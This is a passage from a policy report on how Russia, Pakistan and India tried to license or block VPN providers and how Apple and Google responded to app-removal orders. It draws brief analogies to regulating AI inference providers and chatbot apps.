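Each blocking method also affects users it isn't aimed at. Hosting companies rent out addresses in consecutive blocks, most commonly of 256, so a rule against a whole block cuts off every other customer in it. *Why VPNs in Russia go down by whole subnets* (2026), by the VPN-comparison site VPNLab, reports that Russia moved to such rules in August 2026, though its evidence is an anonymous channel that cited unnamed people in the industry. Blocking by protocol signature disrupts companies, because a bank may link its branches with the same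 protocol that individuals use to reach Instagram. At the end of November 2026, researchers from a project called Red Atlas found dropped connections to foreign servers, including some that deliver content for Apple and Microsoft, on one part of the mobile network MTS. Another part of MTS and the rival network MegaFon did not show the problem.

### Penalties for promoters and users

Blocks on VPN services had led people to look for new ones, so the state next tried to stop people from finding them. In March 2024 Roskomnadzor gained the power to block websites that explain how to reach banned sites or argue for unrestricted access to VPNs. It also pressed app stores to remove VPN apps, and Apple removed about 98 of them in Russia that year, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Apple reveals it bowed to Kremlin pressure to remove 190 apps*.

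In mid-2025 Russia banned advertising for VPNs and made using one an aggravating circumstance in some crimes. The second measure penalised VPN users only if they were convicted of one of those crimes. Using a VPN remained legal, and *Two phones and an app* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, notes that Vladimir Putin's special envoy posts regularly on X, which Russians can't open without a VPN.

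In the same year the government told Roskomnadzor to reach 92% effectiveness in blocking VPNs by 2030. Kolomychenko considers this a vague goal that lets the agency justify its spending whatever the result. The figure could refer to the share of known VPN services, of connections or of all VPN traffic, and a regulator could block 92% of known services while most users kept using VPNs.

### Telegram and the measures of 2026

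Russia began restricting Telegram, by then the country's most popular messaging app, in August 2025 and tightened the restrictions sharply in February 2026. In the second half of March, up to 80% of attempts to reach it failed. In the first ten days of April, it was available without a VPN only 5% of the time, according to OSW (2026), a Polish state research centre on eastern Europe. The 2018 attempt to block Telegram had failed completely, so the new equipment had made blocking more effective. But the restrictions also led millions of people to look for a VPN.

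The state now enlisted companies outside the VPN business. It ordered mobile operators to stop letting customers pay for Apple purchases through their phone accounts, a popular way to buy a VPN. Government offices, banks and large retailers had to turn away website visitors who were using a VPN. Tubridy (2026) confirmed in *Russian Websites Begin Blocking VPN Users as Internet Controls Tighten* that the online shop Ozon and the streaming service Kinopoisk were refusing such visitors on 15 April. The social network VKontakte and the retailer Wildberries still let them in.

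This measure makes a VPN more of a nuisance, because users must keep switching it on and off. It adds friction in Roberts's sense, but some of the burden falls on Russian companies. Traffic to Wildberries fell by 10% around the time the measure began. Experts told the newspaper Kommersant that people keep their VPNs and use the shopping and banking sites less (Meduza, 2026).

Another plan met political opposition. The Digital Development Ministry wanted mobile operators to charge extra for more than 15 gigabytes of foreign data a month. Connections through most VPNs count as foreign, so heavy VPN users would have paid the most. The BBC's Russian service reported a price of 150 roubles per additional gigabyte. There were protests over Telegram, Putin's approval rating fell, and in April he told lawmakers that it was "counterproductive" to concentrate only on bans. The government postponed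 the charge until after the parliamentary elections in September.

The pressure returned soon after the vote. Ten VPN services told the outlet Verstka that restrictions had tightened within a week, according to Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026). By late October the ministry was considering a stricter version of its plan, which would send all foreign traffic through the filtering equipment and cap how much each person could use, on home connections as well as phones. Meduza's *Russia still hasn’t found an effective way to curb VPNs* explains that VPN companies might have avoided such a cap by renting servers in Russia, but a law passed in the summer forbids Russian hosting companies to serve them. The government also plans a register of violators, who could not rent a server in Russia for a year.

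In November the blocking became much faster. *Одна минута на 19 IP-адресов. Администраторы VPN рассказали, как ускорились блокировки* (Antipov, 2026) describes a study of about 1.3 million messages that VPN server administrators exchanged over 15 months. On 5 November one administrator lost 19 IP addresses in a minute, and another lost three-quarters of their servers. Some new addresses stopped working after about three minutes. One specialist's first server lasted more than a year, the next two about 40 days each, and the latest four days.

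The unlicensed market has also become riskier. Complaints of suspected fraud in server deals almost tripled, from 131 in August to 379 in October. Most often, the seller had taken the money and provided nothing.

These messages come from one professional community, so they can't show how much of the country lost access. The study made no network measurements, and its author estimated an error of 10 to 20% in the totals without testing the method. Complaints were most concentrated on 15 August, apparently because of a cooling failure at a foreign data centre rather than censorship. In November, Roskomnadzor's contractors also finished a machine-learning filter costing 2.27 billion roubles, but nobody has shown that it caused the acceleration.

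### How many Russians use a VPN

Roskomnadzor doesn't know how many people use VPNs. A representative of a VPN trade association told The Moscow Times (2026) that if the agency could see every VPN connection, it could block them all. The best data over time comes from the Levada Center, an independent pollster that interviews about 1,600 adults in their homes. The share who said they use VPNs barely changed between March 2022 (*Internet, social networks and VPN*) and March 2024 (*The audience of Internet users, social networks, messengers and VPN services*), then jumped by March 2025 (*Problems with access to Internet resources and using VPN*).

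| Date | Figure | What it counts | Main weakness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 23% | Adults who use a VPN regularly or sometimes | People may not admit it to an interviewer | Levada Center |
| March 2024 | 25% | The same | The same | Levada Center |
| March 2025 | 36% | The same | The same | Levada Center |
| End of 2025 | 7.3 million | Active users of the five most popular apps | Omits every other service | Meduza |
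| March 2026 | 9.2 million | Downloads from Google Play in one month | Counts some people several times | Meduza |
| April 2026 | Over 50% | Russians aged 18 to 45 who admit to using a VPN | Omits older people, who use them least | Kolomychenko |
| April 2026 | Up to 66 million | The whole population, estimated from online searches | Some who search never install one | CEPA |

The 9.2 million downloads are 14 times the March 2025 figure, but downloads are a poor measure of use in Russia, as in Britain. One woman told The Moscow Times that she downloads a new VPN every six months, when the old one stops working, so successful blocking can raise downloads even if nobody new starts using a VPN. Reports also disagree on whether the 9.2 million covers all VPN apps or only the top five.

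As far as these figures show, no measure up to the spring of 2026 reduced the share of Russians who use VPNs. The figures begin too late to test the effect of the 2019 letters. The protocol blocking of 2023 came between two Levada polls whose results differ by less than their margin of error, so it may have held back growth but didn't reverse it. Use rose by about 11 points in the year after the ban on promotion, but Russia also slowed down YouTube that year, which gave people a new reason to want a VPN. By April 2026, OSW put the share at 40% or more. The faster blocking of November is too recent to appear in any of these estimates.

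### Who still reaches the blocked services

The blocks were meant to keep people away from particular services, so they may have had an effect even though the number of VPN users rose. In Levada's polls, 34% of adults used Instagram in March 2021 and 14% in March 2024, two years after the block. Instagram therefore kept about 41% of its audience, or 45% using the later poll's figure of 31% for 2021. If nearly all the remaining users had used Instagram before the block, this is also the share who circumvented it, somewhat below the 53% that Hobbs and Roberts found in the weeks after China's sudden block. Facebook's audience fell from about 10% of adults to 1%, a much larger proportional loss, although the same VPNs were available. Some of the people who left these services would have done so without a block.

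Telegram had more than 94 million users in the first quarter of 2026, only 1.5% fewer than in the previous quarter, according to the audience-measurement company Mediascope, but the block was incomplete for most of that time. In late March, 49% of Russians still read Telegram channels at least once a week, down from 53% a year earlier, according to a Levada survey reported in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Nearly half of Russians continue to use Telegram for news despite blocks* (2026). When Levada asked a different question, about sources of news, only 13% named the channels in July, down from 28% in February. Levada Center's *Основные источники информации и доверие им в июле 2026 года* (2026) attributes the halving to the block.

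Some of the lost audience moved to substitutes. The Turkish messenger BiP, South Korea's KakaoTalk and China's WeChat gained 60% in March, but together they had only about 3.3 million Russian users. The state's own messenger, Max, had over 107 million registered accounts by April, although many people limited their use because they feared surveillance. In July, 13% of Russians got news from Max channels, the same share as from Telegram's.

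Many of the people who left Telegram after the block were not the state's main targets. According to early figures in CEPA's commentary, independent outlets lost 12 to 16% of their Telegram traffic, while pro-government channels lost as much as 40%. Readers who sought out independent news had more reason to set up a VPN.

### Which companies obeyed

Only one domestic company complied with Russia's demand that VPN providers filter their own traffic, but the demand gave the regulator legal grounds to block the others. The orders that worked went to companies with business to lose in Russia. Telecommunications operators installed the filtering equipment, Apple removed apps, and banks and shops turned away customers.

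The state has therefore shifted its licensing efforts to network operators. OSW reports that the government plans much stricter licensing criteria for telecommunications operators, including a higher financial threshold for entering the fixed broadband market. Meduza describes plans to put companies' private networks under close supervision by the FSB, the security service, which would help the state distinguish permitted VPNs from others.

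Big AI companies have more to lose abroad than VPN companies do, since they sell to foreign businesses and often have offices in the countries they serve. They would therefore probably comply with a licensing rule more readily than VPN companies complied with Roskomnadzor in 2019. A small foreign inference provider that runs open-weight models and takes payment online is in much the same position as the nine VPN companies that refused.

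To stop such a provider, a government would have to block it, which is expensive. Russia's budget for the next three years sets aside a record 60 billion roubles for traffic filtering. The proposed cap on foreign data would add costs for people who have never used a VPN, because a Russian web page may load fonts, images or videos from abroad, and traffic between two Russian machines sometimes passes through another country.

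## Pakistan and India: VPN rules that most foreign providers did not accept

Pakistan spent years trying to register the people and businesses that use VPNs before it tried to license the companies that sell them. According to the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority's *Registration of VPN before 30 June 2020* (2020), registration began in 2010 and covered any hidden or encrypted communication. The regulator's stated worry at that time was lost revenue, because a VPN can disguise international phone calls that enter the country over the internet without the usual charges being paid.

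### Deadlines and a failed ban

The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority gave users until the end of June 2020 to register their VPNs, then until the end of July. It extended the deadline again, to the end of September, in *Further Extension in VPN Registration Deadline Till 30th September* (2020). In 2022 it postponed a November deadline to 31 December, as CW Pakistan's *Another Day, Another Extension* (2022) reports. The software industry's trade association, P@SHA, recommended more time on both occasions.

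VPNs became a political issue in February 2024, when the government blocked X, formerly Twitter, and many Pakistanis used VPNs to reach it. In August the regulator's chairman, Hafeezur Rehman, told a parliamentary committee that only approved VPNs would work in future, according to Dawn's *Plan in works to limit VPN use* (2024). The Standard, a Pakistani news site, reports that he also said the use of X had fallen by 70% and that "only 30% of users are using VPN". That would be a circumvention rate of about 30%, below the 53% for Instagram in China and the 41 to 45% for Instagram in Russia. But the report doesn't explain how the regulator measured this, and people who open X through a VPN appear to be in another country, which would make them hard to count.

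Later that month, officials told senators that they could not block VPNs because some services needed them and businesses would suffer, according to The Express Tribune's *Cannot block VPN usage, admits PTA* (2024). In November the regulator threatened to block them anyway and set a deadline of the 30th. The interior ministry urged it to do so, arguing that terrorists used VPNs to hide their communications, The News reported. The prime minister somewhat weakened the official case by congratulating Donald Trump on X, which the government was blocking, as Global Voices (2024) notes.

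Many VPNs slowed down or stopped working on 10 November. The Internet Society's *Pakistan's Open, Globally-Connected Internet is Under Threat* reports that free VPNs no longer opened social media platforms, and that a paid subscription could cost $5 to $10 a month when the average monthly wage was $145. Usage of Proton VPN, one of two services that still worked, rose to more than four and a half times its normal level. Some of that rise probably came from people leaving VPNs that had failed, so it can't show how many people gave up on VPNs.

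The ban failed because the law ministry read the cybercrime act's provisions on social media as not covering the tools people use to reach it, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *2 VPN Providers have registered with PTA* (2025). Digital Rights Monitor's *PAKISTAN* (2024) reports that the regulator extended the deadline without naming a new date.

### The class licence and who holds it

On 17 December 2024 the regulator revived an older permit, the class licence for data services, and required VPN companies to hold it (Pakistan Telecommunication Authority, *PTA Resumes Granting Class Licenses for Data Services*, 2024). A class licence sets the same conditions for every holder. It is issued under the telecommunications act, so the regulator no longer had to rely on the cybercrime law. Under the plan Dawn described that month, local companies bound by Pakistani law would sell VPNs, and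 the regulator would treat all other VPNs as unregistered and block them.

P@SHA had proposed local providers as a way to help Pakistan's roughly 2.5 million freelancers, many of whom work for foreign clients. The licence fee can't have put off a large foreign company, since Dawn gave it as 300,000 rupees (about $1,100) for a nationwide licence lasting 15 years. But CW Pakistan's *PTA Introduces Data Class VPN Licenses While USF Updates Highway Connectivity Gaps* (2025) reports that an applicant must be registered with Pakistan's companies regulator. A foreign provider would therefore need a legal presence in the country, which would give the state someone to fine or prosecute.

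The regulator approved its first two applications in February 2025, with the stated aim of letting businesses use VPNs lawfully (Dawn, 2025). By 18 April it had licensed three companies, and it warned the others that getting a licence would help them avoid disruption (Pakistan Telecommunication Authority, *PTA Grants License to VPN Service Providers Under Class License*, 2025). In November, *PTA commences licencing of VPN service providers under CVAS regime* (Dawn, 2025) listed five licensees.

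The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority's list has 11 companies, although the numbering stops at 10 because two of them share the number 7. The latest entry is dated 18 February 2026.

| Type of company | On the list | Operating |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications companies with older licences (PTCL, NTC and Wateen) | 3 | 3 |
| Microtrack, which has held a data licence since 2020 | 1 | 0 |
| Local companies licensed between February 2025 and February 2026 | 7 | 6 |
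| Large international VPN providers | 0 | 0 |

The seven newcomers look like start-ups, though the list doesn't give their founding dates. Six have launched VPN brands that are probably little known outside Pakistan, such as Kestrel VPN and XyberVeil. Three are single-member companies, which have one shareholder. Two of the newcomers, UKI Conic Solutions and Vision Tech 360, give the same telephone number, and Vision Tech 360 and Qybitz Solutions give the same street number and road in Rawalpindi. A shared adviser could explain this, but the list may also contain fewer independent businesses than entries.

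Other counts of licensed providers differ. CW Pakistan's *PTA Licenses Nine VPN Providers And Launches Dedicated Registration Portal* (2026) names three companies that aren't on the list, and a Senate committee was told in December 2025 that 16 entities had licenses and 12 of those were cleared to start. None of the published counts includes a large international VPN brand.

### What a licensee must do

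Licensees must hand over information when the regulator asks for it, and must supply the security services with interception equipment at their own expense. Dawn found both conditions in the standard terms for data licences. Telecommunications companies already operate under similar terms, and a court in Islamabad heard that their system had to be able to monitor up to 2% of their customers. *PTA resumes VPN provider registration* (Ansari, 2024) reports that officials expected providers to use locally registered data centres.

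A draft that the regulator published for comment in March 2026 would go much further. Under the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority's *Consultation Paper on Class License for the Provision of Intranet Data Communication* (2026), a provider would have to record the time, duration and data volume of every connection, along with the customer's internet address and the address contacted, and keep these records for two years. The provider would also have to block any websites the regulator named, avoid encryption that prevents interception, and prevent "anonymous or untraceable communications" on its service. It could sell to individuals as well as companies, but the regulator could require it to check their identity cards or fingerprints.

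Many VPN companies advertise that they keep no such records. A provider that accepted these terms would have to withdraw that promise and stop giving users access to blocked sites. Russia made the second demand in 2019, and only one provider in ten agreed.

The draft would raise the initial fee to a million rupees, about $3,600, and shorten the licence to ten years. Neither change matters much to a company with millions of subscribers, but the fee might matter to a one-person start-up. The draft would also let the regulator ask licensees for their subscriber numbers and traffic. Those figures would be useful because the current list doesn't show how many customers the 11 companies have.

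### What happened to the services without a licence

Proton reported restrictions on its apps in Pakistan from 22 December 2025, less than six weeks after the regulator named its five licensees. TechRadar's *Pakistan begins blocking unregistered VPN apps* supported this with data from OONI, a project that collects volunteers' tests for blocked websites. The data showed more signs of interference with Proton's site. Daily Pakistan also listed NordVPN, ExpressVPN, Surfshark, Mullvad, Cloudflare WARP and Psiphon as disrupted, but NordVPN told TechRadar that it had noticed nothing, and Surfshark mentioned only a slight drop.

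None of those seven services is on the regulator's list. At least in those first weeks, a company in NordVPN's position had an easy choice, because it would lose almost nothing by refusing the licence and would have to give up most of what it sells to accept it.

Businesses and freelancers who want to keep using their own VPN can register it with the regulator for free, and approval usually takes eight to ten working hours. MEA Tech Watch's *PTA licenses 9 local VPN providers, over 30,000 users registered* (2026) reports more than 30,000 registrations. That is just over 1% of P@SHA's figure of 2.5 million freelancers, though the registrations also include companies. Many freelancers don't need a VPN, so the rate among those who do must be higher, but nobody has published it. This user permit seems to have attracted far more takers than the provider licence.

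### India's directions of 2022

India ordered VPN companies to keep records of their customers but did not require them to get permission. The order came on 28 April 2022 from the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government agency that handles cyberattacks, and also covered data centres, cloud companies and firms that rent out virtual servers. Providers had to record each customer's verified name, address and telephone number, the dates and purpose of the service, the internet addresses they had assigned, and the email and internet address the customer had used to sign up. They had to keep these records for at least five years after the customer left. Failure to comply could bring up to a year in prison, a fine of 100,000 rupees (about $1,300 at the time), or both.

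CERT-In's guidance in May exempted the private networks that companies run for their own staff. The junior minister for information technology, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said VPN companies unwilling to follow the rules would have to leave India.

ExpressVPN, Surfshark, NordVPN and Proton removed their servers from India but continued to serve people there. ExpressVPN announced its removal on 2 June, and Surfshark and NordVPN followed the same month. CERT-In postponed the customer-record rules from late June to 25 September, and Proton removed its servers shortly before the new date.

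ExpressVPN and Surfshark moved the servers for their "Indian" connections to Singapore and Britain. Customers who chose India still appeared to websites to be there, because a server's internet address need not match its location. Proton calls its version Smart Routing. TechRadar's *Pakistan grants first VPN licenses in a bid to regulate VPN* (2025) reports that Proton intended to do the same in Pakistan if the regulator enforced its licence requirement on every provider.

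As in Russia, the companies lost little by withdrawing their servers, since their customers needed foreign servers to open blocked sites. The Indian servers mainly gave nearby customers a faster connection and gave people abroad an Indian IP address, which they could use, for example, to watch Indian television.

CERT-In considered its directions binding on any company that served Indian users, wherever its servers were. Under that reading, a provider that moved its servers to Singapore and kept its Indian customers still had to keep five years of records for the agency. But the provider had no office in India to raid or staff there to prosecute. Small domestic firms could not avoid the rules this way. SnTHostings, an Indian hosting company that also sold a VPN, challenged the directions in the Delhi High Court in September 2022.

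India's order probably left the authorities with less reach over the big foreign VPNs than before. Until 2022 those companies had equipment in India that a court could have ordered the police to examine. The companies said they kept no logs, so the police might have found nothing, but after the companies withdrew there was no equipment left to examine.

### Selection among providers

The regulators had a reasonable case. Many customers share a VPN server's internet address, so an investigator who traces an attack to that address can't identify the attacker unless the provider knows which customer was using it at the time. The records India required would let a provider work this out. Many criminals are careless, and a fraudster who bought the first VPN on offer might well have been caught this way. In a country that disrupts VPNs, licensing also helps lawful businesses such as banks and call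 centres, which want a connection that the state has promised not to disrupt. P@SHA, whose members had suffered from the disruptions, supported the licences for this reason.

But whether a provider accepts this kind of licence depends on its customers. A company that sells secure connections to offices can record which office uses which address without losing business, because its customers are not trying to hide. The same records would defeat the purpose of a service that sells privacy. The providers that accept are therefore mostly those whose customers least need controlling, and people who want to evade the state choose the others. Pakistan could license 50 more start-ups, and so considerably raise the share of providers that comply, without affecting a student who opens blocked sites through Proton.

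Monitoring may also put off some lawful customers. Shahzad Arshad, who chairs an association of Pakistani internet providers, asked in Dawn why a foreign bank would use a local VPN company after the authorities announced they could monitor it.

This kind of selection weakens only when the state can make it hard to operate without a licence, and neither country could do that to a company abroad. Pakistan had blocking equipment but apparently used it unevenly, and it had already conceded that a thorough block would hurt its exporters. India mostly left the foreign services running, but by January 2025 a government order had led Apple and Google to remove several VPN apps from their Indian stores.

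Large AI companies would have less reason to refuse a licence than the VPN companies had, because the conditions would not remove what most of their customers pay for. A programmer loses little when a model's operator checks customers' identities and refuses to help design a pathogen. The few people who want that help would still have a strong reason to look for an unlicensed operator.

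## Removing apps from Apple's and Google's stores

A government that can't punish a foreign VPN company can often pressure the store that supplies its app. Apple and Google distribute most phone apps outside China, so a regulator can write to two large firms instead of hundreds of small ones. Apple also inspects every app before offering it. According to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, the company reviewed about 9.1 million submissions that year, including repeat attempts, and rejected 2.1 million. Removing one more app adds almost nothing to that work, so Apple easily meets Kraakman's condition that gatekeepers can act at reasonable cost.

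App stores also have business to lose in each country. Novaya Gazeta Europe reports that Apple, asked about its Russian removals in late 2024, replied that it could lose its Russian store if it broke local law, and that the US government had encouraged it to stay. In China, Apple also sells and assembles phones. The nine VPN companies that ignored Roskomnadzor in 2019 had nothing comparable at risk.

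In most countries, iPhone owners can install apps only from Apple's store, but the European Commission made Apple admit rival stores in the European Union. Android owners can install apps from several stores or from a file on a website. An order to Apple to remove an app therefore blocks nearly every ordinary way to newly install it on an iPhone, while an order to Google blocks only the most popular way on Android. Samsung and Xiaomi, which run their own Android stores, both removed the AdGuard VPN app in Russia, according to TechRadar's *Russia VPN*.

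China blocks Google's store, so Android users there rely on Chinese ones. In 2019, Ververis, Isaakidis and colleagues searched the leading Chinese store, Tencent's, for VPN apps and found none (*Shedding Light on Mobile App Store Censorship*).

The gap between iPhones and Android phones may be narrowing. *Russia is preparing for a possible restriction that Google has not announced* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a system that Google is starting in four countries to verify the developers of Android apps from outside its stores. If Google extends the system worldwide and rejects developers who fail the check, it will control much of the app distribution outside its stores that now makes Android harder to police.

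### GreatFire's count of missing VPN apps

In July 2024 Roskomnadzor told the news agency Interfax that Apple had removed 25 VPN apps from its Russian store at the regulator's request. GreatFire, a group that began by monitoring censorship in China, checked this figure in AppleCensorship's *Unveiling the Extent of VPN App Removals by Apple* (2024). It listed apps whose name or description advertised a VPN or something similar, and ran more than 63,000 tests on over 360 of them using software that checks whether an app is available in each of Apple's 175 national stores. In mid-September, 98 of the 348 apps it counted were unavailable in the Russian store.

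Apple didn't announce the removals, so GreatFire inferred that each app was removed between the last test that found it in the Russian store and the first that didn't. That interval was about two days for ExpressVPN and five weeks for 17 other apps.

| When the app left the Russian store | Apps |
|---|---|
| Before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 | 14 |
| After the invasion but before the ban on promoting VPNs in March 2024 | 17 |
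| Mid-May to mid-June 2024 | 1 |
| 4 to 7 July 2024 | 13 |
| After 7 July and by 11 August 2024 | 30 |
| After 11 August and by 18 September 2024 | 15 |
| Unclear, but by August 2024 | 8 |

From July to September the store lost 58 apps, more than twice the regulator's figure of 25. The gap may be wider, because The Record lists NordVPN and Proton VPN among the 25, but GreatFire's tests show that both had disappeared from the store before March 2024.

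The table also corrects a figure repeated in news reports. Novaya Gazeta Europe says Apple removed about 98 VPN apps in 2024, but that is GreatFire's total for all years. Between 59 and 67 apps had disappeared in 2024 by mid-September.

To explain the gap, GreatFire suggested that either Roskomnadzor had understated its demands or Apple had removed more apps than Roskomnadzor asked for. Apple denied the second explanation to the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF), according to RSF's *Пособничество Apple в российской цензуре* (2024). In figures published later, Apple attributed 171 Russian removals in 2024 to government demands, which supports its denial. Roskomnadzor could easily have ordered all 58 removals within that total, some of them after its July statement.

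This kind of test shows that an app is missing but not who removed it. The developer may have withdrawn it, as Avast did when it left Russia because of the war. Some of the 14 apps missing before the invasion may never have been available there. GreatFire separately listed close to 30 other apps that had disappeared from every national store, since a small VPN company can go out of business.

GreatFire's best evidence that companies didn't withdraw their apps voluntarily is that the apps disappeared in batches. Eight seem to have disappeared on 8 July, and unrelated companies are unlikely to have all chosen the same day. This argument is good for the July batches but weaker for the apps that disappeared in late August and September, because those dates were more scattered. GreatFire also didn't install the apps, so it doesn't know how many of the 250 that remained worked as VPNs in Russia.

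### Apple's own figures

Apple's country-by-country figures on government demands begin in 2022. Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia’s internet regulator’s request in 2025* (2026) reports that Apple removed 7 apps at Russia's demand in 2022, 12 in 2023, 171 in 2024 and 1,213 in 2025. Russia accounted for 59% of the 2,045 apps that Apple removed at governments' demand worldwide in 2025. Apple doesn't name the apps. The Russian investigative outlet iStories believes that most were VPNs, which is plausible because Roskomnadzor also sent Google 801 demands about circumvention tools in 2025. Russia's figures also include other kinds of app, such as one that Alexei Navalny's organisation made for the 2024 presidential election, which Apple removed that year.

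These figures can't give a provider compliance rate for Apple, because the company publishes the removals and not the demands it refused.

The closest evidence of how an app store enforces a licence comes from China. Apple removed 1,307 apps there in 2024, of which 1,131 were games without the required licence, according to heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report*. The state did not have to find or prosecute the foreign studios that made the games, and it has used the same method against unregistered chatbots. Apple's removals in China fell to 196 in 2025. Apple may already have removed most of the unlicensed games, so the drop doesn't mean that China had become more lenient.

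VPN apps contributed little to those numbers, because Apple had purged them from its Chinese store in 2017 and kept them out. GreatFire describes the purge as complete, and Ververis and colleagues found only a handful of VPN apps left two years later. However, *Western Tech Companies Are Capitulating to Russian Censors* (Darbinyan, 2025) reports that GreatFire's own monitor showed 111 VPN apps missing from the Chinese store in June 2025 and 113 missing from the Russian one. If the purge was complete, the Chinese figure should be far higher. GreatFire assumes that the apps still available in China don't work as VPNs there, but it hasn't tested them.

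India's government had several VPN apps removed from both stores by January 2025. Of the apps of all kinds that Apple removed in 2025, India accounts for 54 and Pakistan for two. Pakistan was licensing VPN companies throughout that year and began to disrupt the unlicensed ones in December, but it relied on its own network equipment to do this and made almost no use of Apple's store.

### Google's refusals

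Google received similar orders in Russia and mostly refused them. Between 12 March and 1 April 2025, Roskomnadzor told it to remove 212 VPNs and related tools. TechRadar's *Russia demands over 200 VPNs are removed from the Play Store* reports that GreatFire then tested 399 VPN apps in Google's Russian store and found only six of the 212 missing, a compliance rate below 3%. One of the six, ExpressVPN, had disappeared months before the order. Another 47 VPN apps that the orders didn't name were also missing, possibly because their developers had withdrawn them.

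Roskomnadzor sent Google 233 more takedown orders in March 2026, bringing the total since 2024 to at least 1,379, according to TechRadar's *Russian censors target Google in VPN takedown push*. Nobody outside Roskomnadzor and Google knows how many of the latest orders Google obeyed. A Russian court fined the company 22.8 million roubles (about $300,000) in February 2026, partly for ignoring such orders. Moscow's Tagansky court fined it another 7.6 million roubles in August, according to Maksimova's (2026) *Московский суд оштрафовал Google за отказ удалить запрещенное приложение*.

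These sums are trivial for Google, and Russia has few ways to collect them. Google's Russian subsidiary filed for bankruptcy in 2022, after the authorities had seized its bank account. Apple also stopped selling its products in Russia that year, but it still had a working app store there that it wanted to keep. Both companies received much the same orders from the same regulator, but only Apple, which had more left to lose in Russia, obeyed. AI companies' compliance may well also depend on how much they have to lose in a country.

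Apple complies with Russia's demands to remove VPN apps, but iPhones are less common than Android phones there. RSF cites a figure of 12% for their share of smartphone sales in 2024, and the mobile operator MTS put it at 8% in 2025. iPhone owners are richer than average, since that 8% of sales brought in 27% of smartphone revenue. Most Russians could still find nearly all the targeted VPN apps in Google's store in the spring of 2025.

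### Apps that connect to a user's own server

Most VPN apps connect users to servers that the provider runs. Others, called clients, supply only the software, and the user enters the details of a server that they or somebody else has set up. The provider of a client has no traffic to filter and no customers to identify, so there would be very little for a licence like Pakistan's or a rule like Russia's to regulate.

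In March 2026 Apple removed several VPN clients from its Russian store, including Streisand, V2Box, v2RayTun and Happ, according to TechRadar's *Apple removes custom VPN clients from Russian App Store amid Telegram crackdown*. On 28 April it told the software company AdGuard that it would also remove AdGuard's TrustTunnel client, because the app "includes content that is illegal in Russia". In *TrustTunnel client for iOS removed from Russia's App Store*, AdGuard replied that the app does nothing without a server and that companies use the same software for their internal networks. It compared the removal to banning web browsers because people can open forbidden sites with them.

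The removals didn't always last. The Moscow Times' *Apple возобновила зачистку VPN по требованиям Роскомнадзора* (2026) reports that Happ disappeared again in June and came back within days, so it must have returned after March. On 27 October Apple removed Incy, which many people had adopted as an alternative to Happ. TechRadar and AdGuard noted that the apps Apple removed in the spring were still in Google's store.

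The AI equivalent of a VPN client is an app that sends questions to an open-weight model on the user's own computer or a rented one. A regulator could order stores to remove such apps, but this would also affect everybody who uses them with harmless models. Removal would also be less effective than it is against VPNs, because a chatbot only has to send and receive text, which a web page in any browser can do, while a VPN needs software with special permissions to reroute all of a phone's traffic.

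### TikTok, DeepSeek and fake nude images

The effect of removing TikTok from American app stores can be separated from the effect of shutting down its service, because the service returned more than three weeks before the app was back in stores. A law passed in April 2024 barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok shut down its service for American users just before the deadline. It restored the service about half a day later, after Donald Trump promised not to enforce the law, but Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until 13 February.

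During the half-day, almost nobody in the country could use the app normally. For more than three weeks after that, people who already had the app could keep watching, but someone with a new phone could not install it from either store. TikTok then let Android users download the app from its website, but it could not do the same for iPhone users. Apple reported removing 39 ByteDance apps but did not report how many people tried to install them in those weeks.

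The Chinese AI company DeepSeek's chatbot became famous in January 2025, and new users in Italy and South Korea soon could not download its app. Italy's data protection authority asked the company how it handled personal information, and the app disappeared from both Italian stores within about a day. The authority then ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, though many people in Italy could still open its website. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in mid-February on the privacy regulator's advice and restored them in late April after revising its privacy terms. Koreans who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

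DeepSeek had also published the weights of R1, its main reasoning model, on 20 January. Anyone in Italy or Korea could download them or use a copy run by another company. This did not matter much to the two regulators, who wanted DeepSeek to receive less personal data, because a Korean who used R1 through another company sent DeepSeek none. But the same removals would have done almost nothing for a regulator who feared what R1 could do.

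Both stores ban apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images, so they can remove one without a government order. In April 2024 Apple removed three such apps after the news site 404 Media pointed them out. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found dozens in the two stores. Apple removed more than two dozen and later let a couple return after their developers submitted changed versions. Developers often present these apps as photo editors or face-swapping apps, and many ordinary editing tools can produce the same images if a user asks for them. A reviewer who checks the description and tries a few innocent pictures may find nothing wrong. Any rule requiring stores to screen apps for dangerous AI abilities would face the same difficulty.

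### Disguised apps and rival governments

Much larger organisations have returned to the stores by disguising their apps. After Apple removed the apps of Russian banks under Western sanctions, the banks began submitting new ones under false names. Gazprombank's was disguised as a game about shooting at flying banknotes, and another bank's as a tool for recording milk yields. Apple usually finds these apps within a day, but many people may have downloaded them by then. Sber, the largest bank, said that nearly 10 million people downloaded one of its apps in under 24 hours, according to IntelliNews' *How Russian firms get their apps into App Store despite sanctions* (2026). The bank's figure looks high, since it equals about seven years of Russian iPhone sales at the 2025 rate. An expert quoted by the newspaper Kommersant estimated that a new app costs several thousand dollars and that 10,000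 installations would cover this.

Apple removed the social network VKontakte from its App Store in June 2026. On 1 December, VKontakte returned disguised as an app for dog owners and urged people to download it while they could, according to Meduza's *VK, Russia’s largest social media platform, returns to Apple’s App Store* (2026). The app had disappeared from the store by the next day, Meduza's *VK sneaked its app back into the App Store* (2026) reports.

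Disguising an app works best when the company can tell its existing customers what to look for, as a bank can. It suits an unlicensed AI company that already has many users, but does little for one trying to attract new users. It also helps fraudsters, because customers who have learned to install their bank's app under a strange name are easier to fool. Darbinyan warns of the same risk with copies of VPN apps.

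Apple has removed VPN apps at Russia's request and Russian apps because of Western sanctions. In July 2026 its App Store began to fail in Russia the day after an ultimatum to the company from Roskomnadzor, the Russian communications regulator, expired. Roskomnadzor denied blocking the store. Other states also give orders to the companies that run global app stores, so a state that relies on these stores to enforce its licences may find that its orders conflict with theirs.

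### What a removal changes and what it leaves in place

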